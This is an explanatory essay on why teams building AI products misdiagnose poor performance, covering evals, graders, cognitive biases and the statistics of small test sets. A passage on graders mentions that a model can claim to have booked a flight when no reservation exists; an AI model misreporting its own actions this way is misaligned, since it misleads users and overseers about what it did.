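# Why teams fail to diagnose AI product underperformance as an evaluation problem

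## What evaluating an AI product means, and what an evaluation problem is

An AI product is software that relies on a machine-learning model for part of its work. In many current products that model is a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text and produces new text in answer to an instruction. Few companies that build such products make the model themselves. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents (products in which the model can take actions as well as write) were in live or pilot use. Fourteen of them used an off-the-shelf model without training it further. Such a team builds, and can change, the rest of the product. Evaluation is how the team finds out whether the whole product, including the model, does its job.

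A customer support assistant on an online shop's website is one example of an AI product. A customer types into the chat window, which is the interface, that she bought some boots three weeks ago and would like to return them. The shop's developers have written a prompt, a standing set of instructions for how the assistant should behave. A retrieval step searches the shop's help pages and gives the model the closest matches, ideally including the returns policy. The model can also call tools, which are small functions that the developers provide, such as one that looks up an order and another that issues a refund. Here, it calls the order lookup, gets the date of purchase, and writes a reply. Engineers call the software that holds all this together the harness. It gives the model its instructions, context and tools, and handles the model's output. A trace is the full record of one run, from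 the customer's message through the retrieved pages and tool calls to the final reply.

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of the product, with defined inputs, a rule for judging the outputs and a recorded result. A test case is one input with a stated criterion for success. For the shop, the input might be the message about the boots, an order dated three weeks ago and a policy that allows returns for 14 days. The assistant passes if it declines the return and gives the 14-day limit. The grader determines whether the assistant passes, and it can be a few lines of code, a person, or a second language model, called a judge model.

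Most test cases need more than one grader. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and finished within ten turns, and that the shop's records show a processed refund and a resolved ticket. A judge model assesses whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. Checking the records matters because a language model can write that it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation, and a grader that read only the closing message would pass that response.

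### Testing the model and testing the product

People also use "evals" to mean public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks on which anyone can compare models. Companies that supply models publish their scores on these. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* (2026), a question-and-answer guide, contrasts them with product evals using the example of an agent that cancels orders for a shop. The shop needs to know whether the agent picked the correct order, and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, gives little information about either, since the benchmark has no connection to the shop's systems.

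OpenAI makes the same distinction between "frontier" evals of models and "contextual" evals of a single product or workflow. *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own teams have written dozens of contextual evals for internal use. If the company that trained the model can't predict from benchmark scores how it will perform in a particular workflow, a company that only pays to use the model is even less likely to be able to.

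A change that improves an AI product in one deployment may not improve it in another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the software company EPAM Systems, reports the effects of one configuration change to a system that classifies what a user wants. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, fell by 3.4 points on a second and did not change on a third. A team that had read only about the first deployment would have copied the change with confidence. Some of the paper's comparisons rest on small samples or single runs, so the exact sizes may not hold up.

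Benchmarks help teams shortlist models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in early 2025. Several consulted leaderboards when choosing a model, but nobody ran the large benchmark suites on a finished product, and one called the suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Each team therefore has to write its own tests, largely from scratch. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes this duplicated effort to the lack of shared benchmarks for applications.

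### Before release and after it

The tests described so far run offline, which means the team runs a set of cases against a new version before any customer uses it. Once the assistant is live, the team can learn about it in other ways. The table applies Anthropic's comparison of the main ones to the shop.

| Method | What the shop does | What it can learn | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
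| Offline evaluation | Runs stored test cases on a new prompt or model before release | Whether the assistant still handles the cases the team thought of | False confidence if the cases do not resemble real use |
| Production monitoring | Tracks errors and samples live conversations | How the assistant behaves with real customers | Customers meet the problem first, and there is usually no correct answer to grade against |
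| A/B test | Gives some customers the old version and some the new | Whether customers' outcomes change | Takes days or weeks, and says little about why |
| User feedback | Collects complaints and thumbs-down clicks | Problems nobody anticipated | Sparse, and customers rarely explain what failed |

None of these methods replaces the others. An A/B test might show that customers with the new version return to the chat more often, which could mean that they like it or that their first answer was wrong. Someone has to read conversations to find out which, and a failure they find can become a new offline test case.

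### Husain's claim

In March 2024 Hamel Husain, an engineer who had worked with language models for five years, published *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, an essay that many developers of AI products still use as a starting point. Husain (2024) wrote that unsuccessful products almost always share one root cause: "a failure to create robust evaluation systems".

To improve an AI product quickly, Husain argues, a team has to judge its quality, debug what goes wrong and change the system. He found that many teams do only the last of these. They rewrite the prompt, look at a few answers and rewrite it again, which gets them to a good demonstration and not much further. His example is Lucy, an assistant that the company Rechat made for estate agents. Changes to the prompt improved Lucy quickly at first, but progress stalled as it took on more tasks. Fixing one failure brought out others, the prompt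 filled up with special cases, and the developers had only informal impressions of how well Lucy was doing across its tasks. According to Husain, the solution was to build tests, some of them very simple. For example, if a request for a house should match exactly one listing, a line of code checks that exactly one comes back.

Husain was an independent consultant helping companies build AI products when he wrote the essay. He now sells a course on evaluation, and he and his co-teacher Shreya Shankar have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. He has probably seen more struggling products up close than most people, and he also earns a living from the remedy he recommends. The essay contains one worked case and no count of failed products, so judging whether its claim is true requires outside evidence. It first requires settling what the claim covers, because Husain's idea of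 an evaluation system includes automated checks, reviews of traces by people and judge models, and A/B tests, and a team can fall short of that in very different ways.

### Three situations that go by one name

The plainest case is a team that measures nothing. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products. Seven of them (25.9 per cent) had no explicit evaluation criteria, and seventeen had low confidence in whether a model update improved their product. One practitioner who spoke to van der Maden and colleagues described teams that "launch without evaluating".

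Informal evaluation is more common than none at all. Twelve of those 19 practitioners began with what they call vibe checks, meaning that someone tries a few inputs and sees whether the answers seem good. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists relying on vibe checks alone as a mistake, while van der Maden and colleagues defend them as a necessary first step. These positions are closer than they seem, because a spot check becomes an evaluation once somebody can repeat it, even if it stays just as subjective. One interviewee, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for a whole cast of characters, scored each result out of ten and kept the scores in a large spreadsheet. She described the method as based on vibes, but it had defined inputs, a grader (herself) and a recorded result.

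Teams without a test set may still measure their product in other ways. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs to run again after every change. They relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In the accompanying survey, 74 per cent of the 31 respondents who described their methods had people check outputs for correctness.

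Other teams measure the wrong thing. Van der Maden and colleagues separate three decisions that tend to blur together: which quality the team cares about, which researchers call the construct; which measurement will stand for it; and what level counts as good enough, which is the criterion. The shop's construct might be helpfulness, its measurement the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human agent, and its criterion 80 per cent. A customer who gives up in frustration counts as a success on that measure. The shop could therefore meet its criterion every week while its customers went elsewhere, and adding more test cases of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Tests of the system may not detect such losses at all. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and its intended users can still abandon it.

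Other teams measure something worth measuring but cannot act on the result. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 interviewees had encountered it. Some results are too vague to act on. A tester found one chatbot patronising, and its developers accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Precise results can be just as hard to use. One designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten does not help anyone who does not know what caused it. Sometimes nobody will decide what to do about a bad result. One interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly, and got no answer.

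These situations can overlap. The last team chose to measure groundedness, the degree to which an answer rests on the documents provided, because it was the quality the product managers "were rejecting the least". So the team may have had a poor measure as well as no plan for using it.

Distinguishing these situations is still useful because their remedies differ. If a team measures nothing, almost any repeatable test is an improvement. If its measure is wrong, more testing produces more misplaced confidence. If it cannot act on its results, it needs a way to trace a bad score to a part of the system, or a manager willing to delay a launch. The distinction also affects how much Husain's claim asserts. If the claim means that failed products had no tests, it is specific and could easily be false. If it covers any shortcoming in measuring or in using the results, it is hard to imagine a failed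 product it would exclude.

### Why a product fails and why nobody finds out

Suppose the shop has cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 but hasn't taken down the old help page. Retrieval keeps finding that page, so the assistant tells the customer with the three-week-old boots that she can return them.

ASQ's *Eight Disciplines 8D* sets out a standard car-industry procedure that requires investigators to establish both why a problem occurred and why it went unnoticed. Siemens calls the first reason the "occur cause" and the second, which explains how the defect reached the customer, the "escape cause". At the shop, the occur cause of the wrong answer was an outdated page, and the escape cause was the lack of a test case for returns under the new policy.

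Missing evaluation is a cause of the second kind. If the shop had had an excellent set of tests, the old page would still have produced the wrong answer, but in a test run. Deleting the page would have fixed the answer even without tests. The missing test case affects how long the fault lasts and what the developers do in the meantime. They may add a line about returns to the prompt, or pay for a stronger model, which will follow the outdated page even more closely.

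Husain's phrase "root cause" therefore makes sense for the history of a product but not for any single bad answer, since missing evaluation doesn't appear in a trace. Supporting the claim would require evidence that teams without good tests leave faults in place, or work on the wrong ones, more than other teams do.

The analogy with manufacturing is weak in one respect. A drawing fixes a car part's dimensions before anyone makes it, whereas the developers of a support assistant often have not decided what a correct answer is. If the returns policy doesn't cover boots that the customer has worn once outdoors, two engineers may each assume a different rule and never discover the disagreement. They would have to choose a rule to write a test case, which is why Anthropic recommends writing test cases early. Here the bad answer and the missing test both result from the same undecided question,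 so the two kinds of cause are harder to separate than in a factory.

According to Anthropic, teams can get surprisingly far in a product's early stages with manual testing and intuition. Problems arise after launch, when users report that the assistant feels worse since the last change and the developers have no way to check. They can only guess, change something and wait for the next complaint.

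## How a complaint becomes a guess about the model, the prompt or the users

Suppose the customer returns her boots and the shop refuses a refund because she missed the new 14-day deadline. She complains that the assistant told her she could return them. A developer types her message into the chat window and gets the same wrong answer. The prompt doesn't mention the new deadline, which looks like the explanation. The developer adds a line saying that customers have 14 days to return an item, then asks about the boots again. The answer is now correct, as are the answers about a jacket and a handbag, so the developer closes the ticket.

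Every step was reasonable, but the old help page is still online. It also lists free return postage, which the shop no longer offers. When another customer complains that the assistant promised her free postage, the developer treats this as a new fault and adds another line to the prompt.

The developer could have found the page within minutes by opening the trace, but this seemed unnecessary because they already had an explanation. Reproducing the complaint showed that the fault was real, but not how common it was or which other answers shared its cause. Three correct answers are also too few to show much. Since the developer didn't save the customer's message as a test case, nobody will notice if a later change brings the wrong answer back.

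For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on language-model features at Microsoft. Ten described bugs that had reached the live product, which the researchers attributed to inadequate testing and overlooked edge cases. One manager said that after any change to the model or the prompt "you have to go through everything again". A busy developer might well recheck only the case in the complaint instead of rechecking everything.

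### What people blame first

The prompt is easy to blame because it is easy to change. It is in plain English, an edit takes a minute, and the next answer will probably look different. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, people wrote the prompt by hand, with or without a model's help, for 79 per cent of deployed agents. To show that the prompt is at fault, a developer would have to find a missing or ambiguous instruction and show that correcting it fixes the whole group of similar cases without making other cases worse. The shop's developer tested three similar cases and no others.

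It is easy to blame a weak model because the model wrote the wrong sentence and suppliers keep releasing better ones. A team can check by giving the current model the correct policy and purchase date by hand. If it still approves the return, and a stronger model with the same material declines it, the problem is the weaker model. Upgrading without this check can make the product worse. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because their prompts and harnesses depended on how the old models behaved.

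Sometimes the model has changed without the team knowing. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a smart-home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After the supplier updates the model without notice, the assistant sometimes only asks whether the user wants a lamp on. The developer would be right to blame the model, but would need results saved from before the update to prove it.

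Retrieval is another common source of trouble, and a developer who suspects it may start adjusting how the search ranks pages. The trace shows whether that makes sense. Retrieval is at fault if the correct page exists and the search missed it, but not if the model received that page and still answered incorrectly. At the shop, the search found the page that best matched the question, and a better search would have returned the same page.

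When faults turn up all over a product, the team starts to doubt its whole design. It may suspect that it chose the wrong framework or should have split the assistant into several agents. Demonstrations of a new framework show everything working, so comparing them with a struggling product is never fair. For a fair comparison, the team would run the same cases through the current design and a simpler alternative. Few teams have made any comparison of this kind. Only 39 per cent of the respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey had compared their agent with existing software or people doing the same job, and 26 per cent said that no meaningful baseline existed.

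Teams blame users because users type things nobody planned for, and the odd messages are the ones colleagues repeat to each other. To blame users fairly, a team has to read enough conversations to know what people usually ask, and decide which requests the product should handle. But privacy rules at Microsoft keep some developers from reading commercial customers' conversations, and one interviewee told Nahar and colleagues that this made it hard to understand what was working.

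A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a developer who can't reproduce a complaint may attribute it to bad luck. Chance failures still have a rate, which the developer can learn only by asking the same question many times and counting the wrong answers. If the model gets a question wrong once in 50 runs, it will mislead about 20 of every thousand customers who ask it.

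Ordinary programming bugs are another possible cause, though they are easy to overlook when the symptom is a strange sentence from a model. If the shop's code gave the model the delivery date instead of the purchase date, the assistant would misjudge deadlines however good the model and the prompt were. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes tests for harness code and used it on ten popular open-source agents. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

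Many of the practitioners who spoke to van der Maden and colleagues could not tell whether the prompt, retrieval or the model had caused a failure. A developer who cannot tell is likely to start with whatever is quickest to change.

### Lucy's plateau

Changing the prompt often works at first, which makes it hard to give up. Rechat's assistant, Lucy, lets estate agents manage contracts, search listings, produce marketing material and arrange appointments by typing requests. Prompt changes improved Lucy at first, but as it took on more tasks, progress reached the plateau Husain described. Fixes caused new failures, the prompt kept growing, and the team had little beyond spot checks to judge how well Lucy worked.

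These problems probably made each other worse. An instruction added for one task can change the answers on another. A team that relies on spot checks will often learn of the change from a user, and its natural response is to add another instruction.

Husain and the Rechat team broke each of Lucy's features into situations and wrote tests for them. To test how Lucy handled contacts, they had a language model write 50 requests to create a contact, each with a follow-up request to look it up. If the client database did not return exactly one result, either creating the contact or finding it had failed. Another test searched Lucy's replies for the long identification codes that the database attaches to its records. The prompt already included an instruction to leave these out, and the test checked whether the instruction worked.

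Rechat built up hundreds of such tests, ran them automatically and charted the results. The team also made a viewer for reading Lucy's conversations, with links to the trace and the client's records, because finding out what Lucy had done required checking several systems. People could correct Lucy's replies in the viewer, and the team could use the corrected replies to train the model further. According to Husain, further training fixed many failures that prompt changes alone could not. The developers could hardly have known from spot checks that rewriting the prompt again would not be enough to fix those failures.

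Husain includes a chart in which one error becomes rarer after a fix, but gives no overall before-and-after figures for Lucy and no comparison that would separate the effect of the tests from that of hiring an experienced consultant. Lucy's history is a believable account of how fixing prompts stops working, but it is much weaker evidence of how large an improvement testing brings.

### Why a wrong explanation survives

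In a study published in 1960 as *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 students the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10 and 12, heard that they fitted, and announced the guess as the answer after a few more similar sets. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one.

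Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that it is often sensible to test a guess on cases that should fit it. Whether this exposes a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the shop's developer believed that the assistant got every question about returns wrong, when it got only those about footwear wrong. Asking about returning a jacket would produce a correct answer and refute the belief.

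If the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's puzzle, cases that fit it can't refute it, because they all fit the wider rule too. The shop's developer thought the fault affected only questions about the returns deadline, when it affected everything on the old page. The questions about the boots, the jacket and the handbag were all about the deadline. To discover the mistake, the developer had to ask a question they expected the assistant to answer correctly, such as who pays for postage.

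In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Barbee Teasley and colleagues found the same preference for confirming cases in people testing conventional software.

A single memorable case can also outweigh information about what is typical. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people an interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The interview shifted their opinion of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was not typical. A furious complaint to the chief executive may similarly shift a team's idea of what its assistant usually gets wrong.

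People also tend to reach for familiar tools. In *The Conduct of Inquiry*, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan (1964) illustrated this habit among scientists with the old joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a street lamp, far from where he dropped them, because the light is better there. Kaplan offered no experimental evidence, but Abraham Luchins (1942) had reported a relevant experiment in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*. People who had solved several water-measuring puzzles by one long method kept using it on puzzles with a much shorter solution.

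Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes a team that seems to have done something similar. Its technical lead was enthusiastically presenting the product's architecture, including retrieval, a router and a new framework, when Husain interrupted to ask how the team measured whether any of it worked. The room went quiet. He says this has happened dozens of times in two years and doesn't surprise him, because new tools come out every week and teams can control which database or framework they choose. He adds that the successful teams among the 30 or more companies he has helped hardly talk about tools. These are a consultant's recollections, and companies with struggling products are probably more likely to hire one, so the scene can't show how common the habit is.

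None of the psychologists studied people who build AI products, so applying their findings to these teams is an inference. It is fairly safe for the tendency to look for confirming cases, since people do the same with other software. It is more speculative for the effects of a furious complaint or a familiar tool, because colleagues can correct one another, while the experiments tested people alone.

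### Impressions with the wrong sign

A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that developers who have worked with a product before and after a change may still misjudge whether it helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time.

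The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, but every value in the interval is a slowdown. The programmers believed they had been faster even though they had reported the time for each task themselves.

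This result does not describe today's coding tools. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again. METR (2026) reported in February that they had needed 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 newcomers needed an estimated 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

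The error of judgement is a separate finding from the slowdown. Even in 2025, METR thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers" (METR, 2025). In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR reviewed seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

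In the trial, programmers judged their own speed, which is a different task from judging an assistant's answers. But like the shop's developer, they were comparing what they had just seen with a guess about what would have happened otherwise. No programmer did the same task both with and without AI, and the developer never sees the old and new prompts answer the same hundred customers.

### How teams check their products

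Nahar and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey at Microsoft. They emailed 12,878 people, of whom 332 responded and 182 went on to the questions about language models. The response rate was below 3 per cent, so the figures are a rough guide to one large company in 2024.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Spending manual effort on testing | 76.6% |
| Finding evaluations by language models unreliable | 65.6% |
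| Having used a language model to judge subjective qualities | 50.6% |
| Choosing metrics ad hoc | 46.5% |
| Having used A/B tests to compare versions | 36.7% |
| Lacking proper evaluation, or evaluating inconsistently | 36.3% |
| Having run offline evaluations automatically on a schedule | 29.6% |

Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these survey figures, saying that teams spend 76.6 per cent of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3 per cent have proper evaluation. In fact, 76.6 per cent is the share of respondents who tested manually, and 36.3 per cent is the share who reported a problem with evaluation. The survey's results are less bleak than the citation suggests. Most respondents did check their products, but largely by hand, and fewer than a third had used a scheduled test.

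Human checking also came first in Pan and colleagues' survey a year later. Judge models came second, at 52 per cent, and fixed rules third, at 42 per cent. Seven of the 20 teams they interviewed relied on expert review while building their own test sets from scratch. Microsoft sells tools for evaluating AI products, and four of the six people who wrote the Microsoft survey worked for Microsoft Research. Most of Pan's group are at universities, and the rest are at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

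Two studies avoided surveys' reliance on self-reports by counting the tests in public code. In one, Xiong and colleagues looked at the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, such as code that reads a refund request from the model and calls the refund tool. Across the ten agents they studied, the existing tests ran an average of 44 per cent of the lines in this code, with a range from 5 to 93 per cent. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests caught about a third.

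Hasan and colleagues examined unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70 per cent of the testing effort went into the tools and workflows around the model, which behave predictably. Less than 5 per cent went into the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in only about 1 per cent of the tests. Some of these projects may evaluate their prompts in a spreadsheet or a separate tool, which the study would not have counted. If a project doesn't, a developer can add a line about returns to the prompt and every test will still pass, even if the new line makes other answers worse.

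## Why a few trial runs cannot show whether a change helped

Suppose the shop has fixed its help pages, but the assistant still gets one in ten questions about exchanges wrong, at random. A customer complains about a wrong answer, so the developer rewrites a sentence in the prompt and asks the customer's question again. Even if the new sentence makes no difference, the answer will be right nine times out of ten, and the edit will seem to have worked. Asking three times is not much better, since a useless edit passes all three checks 73 per cent of the time.

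The developer can go on like this for months without learning which edits worked, because useful and useless edits mostly produce the same result.

### What ten clean checks rule out

If an assistant fails at rate p, each check passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who tries ten questions on an assistant that misleads 10 per cent of customers will therefore find nothing wrong 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

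The same formula shows how bad the assistant could still be after ten clean checks. If it failed 26 per cent of the time, all ten checks would pass only 5 per cent of the time. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the developer can therefore rule out failure rates above 26 per cent, but not lower ones. For larger numbers of checks, dividing three by the number of checks gives nearly the same bound, so 100 clean checks rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, and 300 rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

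These figures assume that the checks are independent and resemble what customers ask. The developer's earlier questions about boots, a jacket and a handbag were neither independent nor representative, since all three depended on the same returns deadline. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of related questions on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, tripled when Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage.

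The usual formula for error bars also fails on small tests. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so ten passes out of ten produce an error bar of zero width, as if the assistant could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found the usual intervals too narrow. Even with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's (1927) interval, each of which takes a line or two of code. For ten passes out of ten, Wilson's interval runs from 72 to 100 per cent.

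### The best of eight equal prompts

Developers often try several prompts and keep the one that does best. Suppose a team tests eight equally good prompts on ten cases each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 70 per cent. Each prompt has a 15 per cent chance of scoring nine or ten, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73 per cent. The best of the eight scores 8.9 out of ten on average.

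The team will credit the winning prompt's wording for its high score. When the assistant then gets 70 per cent of customers' questions right, the team may decide that the supplier has changed the model or that customers are asking harder questions, even though only the test score was unusual.

The calculation assumes that each answer independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the assistant always got the same seven cases right and the same three wrong, all eight prompts would score seven, and none would come out ahead by luck. Real products fall somewhere between these two extremes.

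Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in programs that rewrite prompts automatically and keep the versions that score best. To estimate the real improvement, they also scored the prompts on 600 questions not used to choose them. When one program, GEPA, used 16 questions to choose a prompt for sorting bank customers' queries, its scores showed an improvement of 18.8 percentage points, but the real improvement was 1.2. With 256 questions, GEPA's scores were within 3 points of the real figures on all three tasks they tested.

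The result was worse when the starting prompt was already good. Hu and Tang had a model rewrite a competent prompt and choose between versions by their scores on 16 questions. In the first four runs on each of two tasks, accuracy appeared to rise by 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. A developer refining a mature prompt against a handful of favourite questions is in much the same position, although Hu and Tang used fairly small models and did not study people.

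A prompt can still be better than the original even if luck inflated its score. On a task of sorting questions by type, GEPA appeared to gain 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), another study of automatic rewriting, the edited prompt did better on the cases used for tuning in 12 runs, and in nine of those it also did better on fresh cases. Across all 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on the tuning cases and 5.2 on the fresh ones.

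Sometimes chance can account for the whole gain from picking the best prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the gain from the best of 36 prompts with the gain expected from luck alone. On a collection of online comments, the best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance if all 36 prompts were equally good. On a second dataset, the best prompt's gain was 2.7 times what chance would produce, so the search had found a real improvement.

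The remedy is to reserve some cases and use them only to compare the old prompt with the final choice. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a prompt chosen on 24 tasks and then tested on 500 with no topics in common. On those 500, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.78, a real gain but smaller than on the 24. Hu and Tang found that 64 reserved cases were enough to remove the exaggeration on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. They also found that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not lead to better prompts overall.

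### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the team has only two versions, old and new, and wants to know whether the new one is better. If a version's true success rate is p, its score on n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the two versions have true success rates p₁ and p₂, and each runs on its own set of n cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

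By convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5 per cent of the time when the versions are equally good. The team also wants a good chance of noticing a real improvement. For an 80 per cent chance, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

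n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Old success rate | New success rate | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 60% | 80% | 79 |
| 70% | 80% | 291 |
| 80% | 85% | 903 |
| 90% | 92% | 3,211 |

The size of the improvement matters most because the formula squares it. An improvement half as large needs roughly four times as many cases.

Early in a product's life, one change may take it from working half the time to working most of the time, and a few dozen cases are enough to show that. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 cases is therefore sensible. Once the product is right 80 per cent of the time, most remaining improvements are small, and a few dozen cases are too few to detect them. A team that came to trust its quick checks in the first month had good reason to, and it gets no obvious sign when they stop working.

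With ten cases per version, an improvement from 80 to 85 per cent is very hard to detect. The better version scores higher only half the time. It ties 23 per cent of the time and scores lower 27 per cent of the time, so the team would reject a real improvement in more than a quarter of such tests.

Published comparisons have the same weakness. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public ranking of models and reports that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

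A product team does not always need a statistically significant result, however. If two prompts cost the same and one must go live today, the one that scored higher is the better choice. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for small tests partly because it gives the probability that one version is better than the other. If the old prompt passes seven cases out of ten and the new one passes nine, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, that probability is 84 per cent. This is good enough for choosing a prompt that is easy to change back, but a poor basis for telling colleagues that the problem is solved. The figure also applies only if the new prompt was the only alternative tested, and is far too high if the team picked that prompt as the best of eight.

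### Running both versions on the same cases

A team needs fewer cases if it tests both versions on the same ones. If each version gets a different set, one may score higher because its cases were easier. Using the same cases largely removes that source of luck, and only the cases where the versions' results differ provide evidence about which is better.

In the example of an improvement from 80 to 85 per cent, two versions whose successes were unrelated would get different results on 29 per cent of cases. Editing one line of a prompt will probably change far fewer results. If the edit fixes 7.5 per cent of cases and breaks 2.5 per cent, the results differ on 10 per cent, and the team needs to run both versions on about 306 shared cases, instead of 903 separate cases for each version.

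Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two systems answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". Detecting a 3-point difference still took 969 questions in Miller's worked example, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new public benchmark. Few teams could write that many cases for a shop's AI assistant.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For an assistant that passes 80 of 100 cases, this is 4 points, so a difference of less than about 8 points is weak evidence that a change helped. Wang's finding comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and two versions of one prompt may well be more alike than two different models, which would make the error smaller.

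Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to calculate error bars. Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues accept this method for tests with thousands of questions but reject it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. Most product teams have tens of cases, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice fits them better.

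### When the same question gets different answers

Testing both versions on the same cases does not remove the luck in each answer. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs, for a total of 60,000 runs. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

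Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely word, did not eliminate the variation between runs. Small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change a word. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The model then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to look through the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and succeeded. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this also changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

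Other parts of a product can also make results vary between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, failing tools and slow outside services among the causes. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, the same model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

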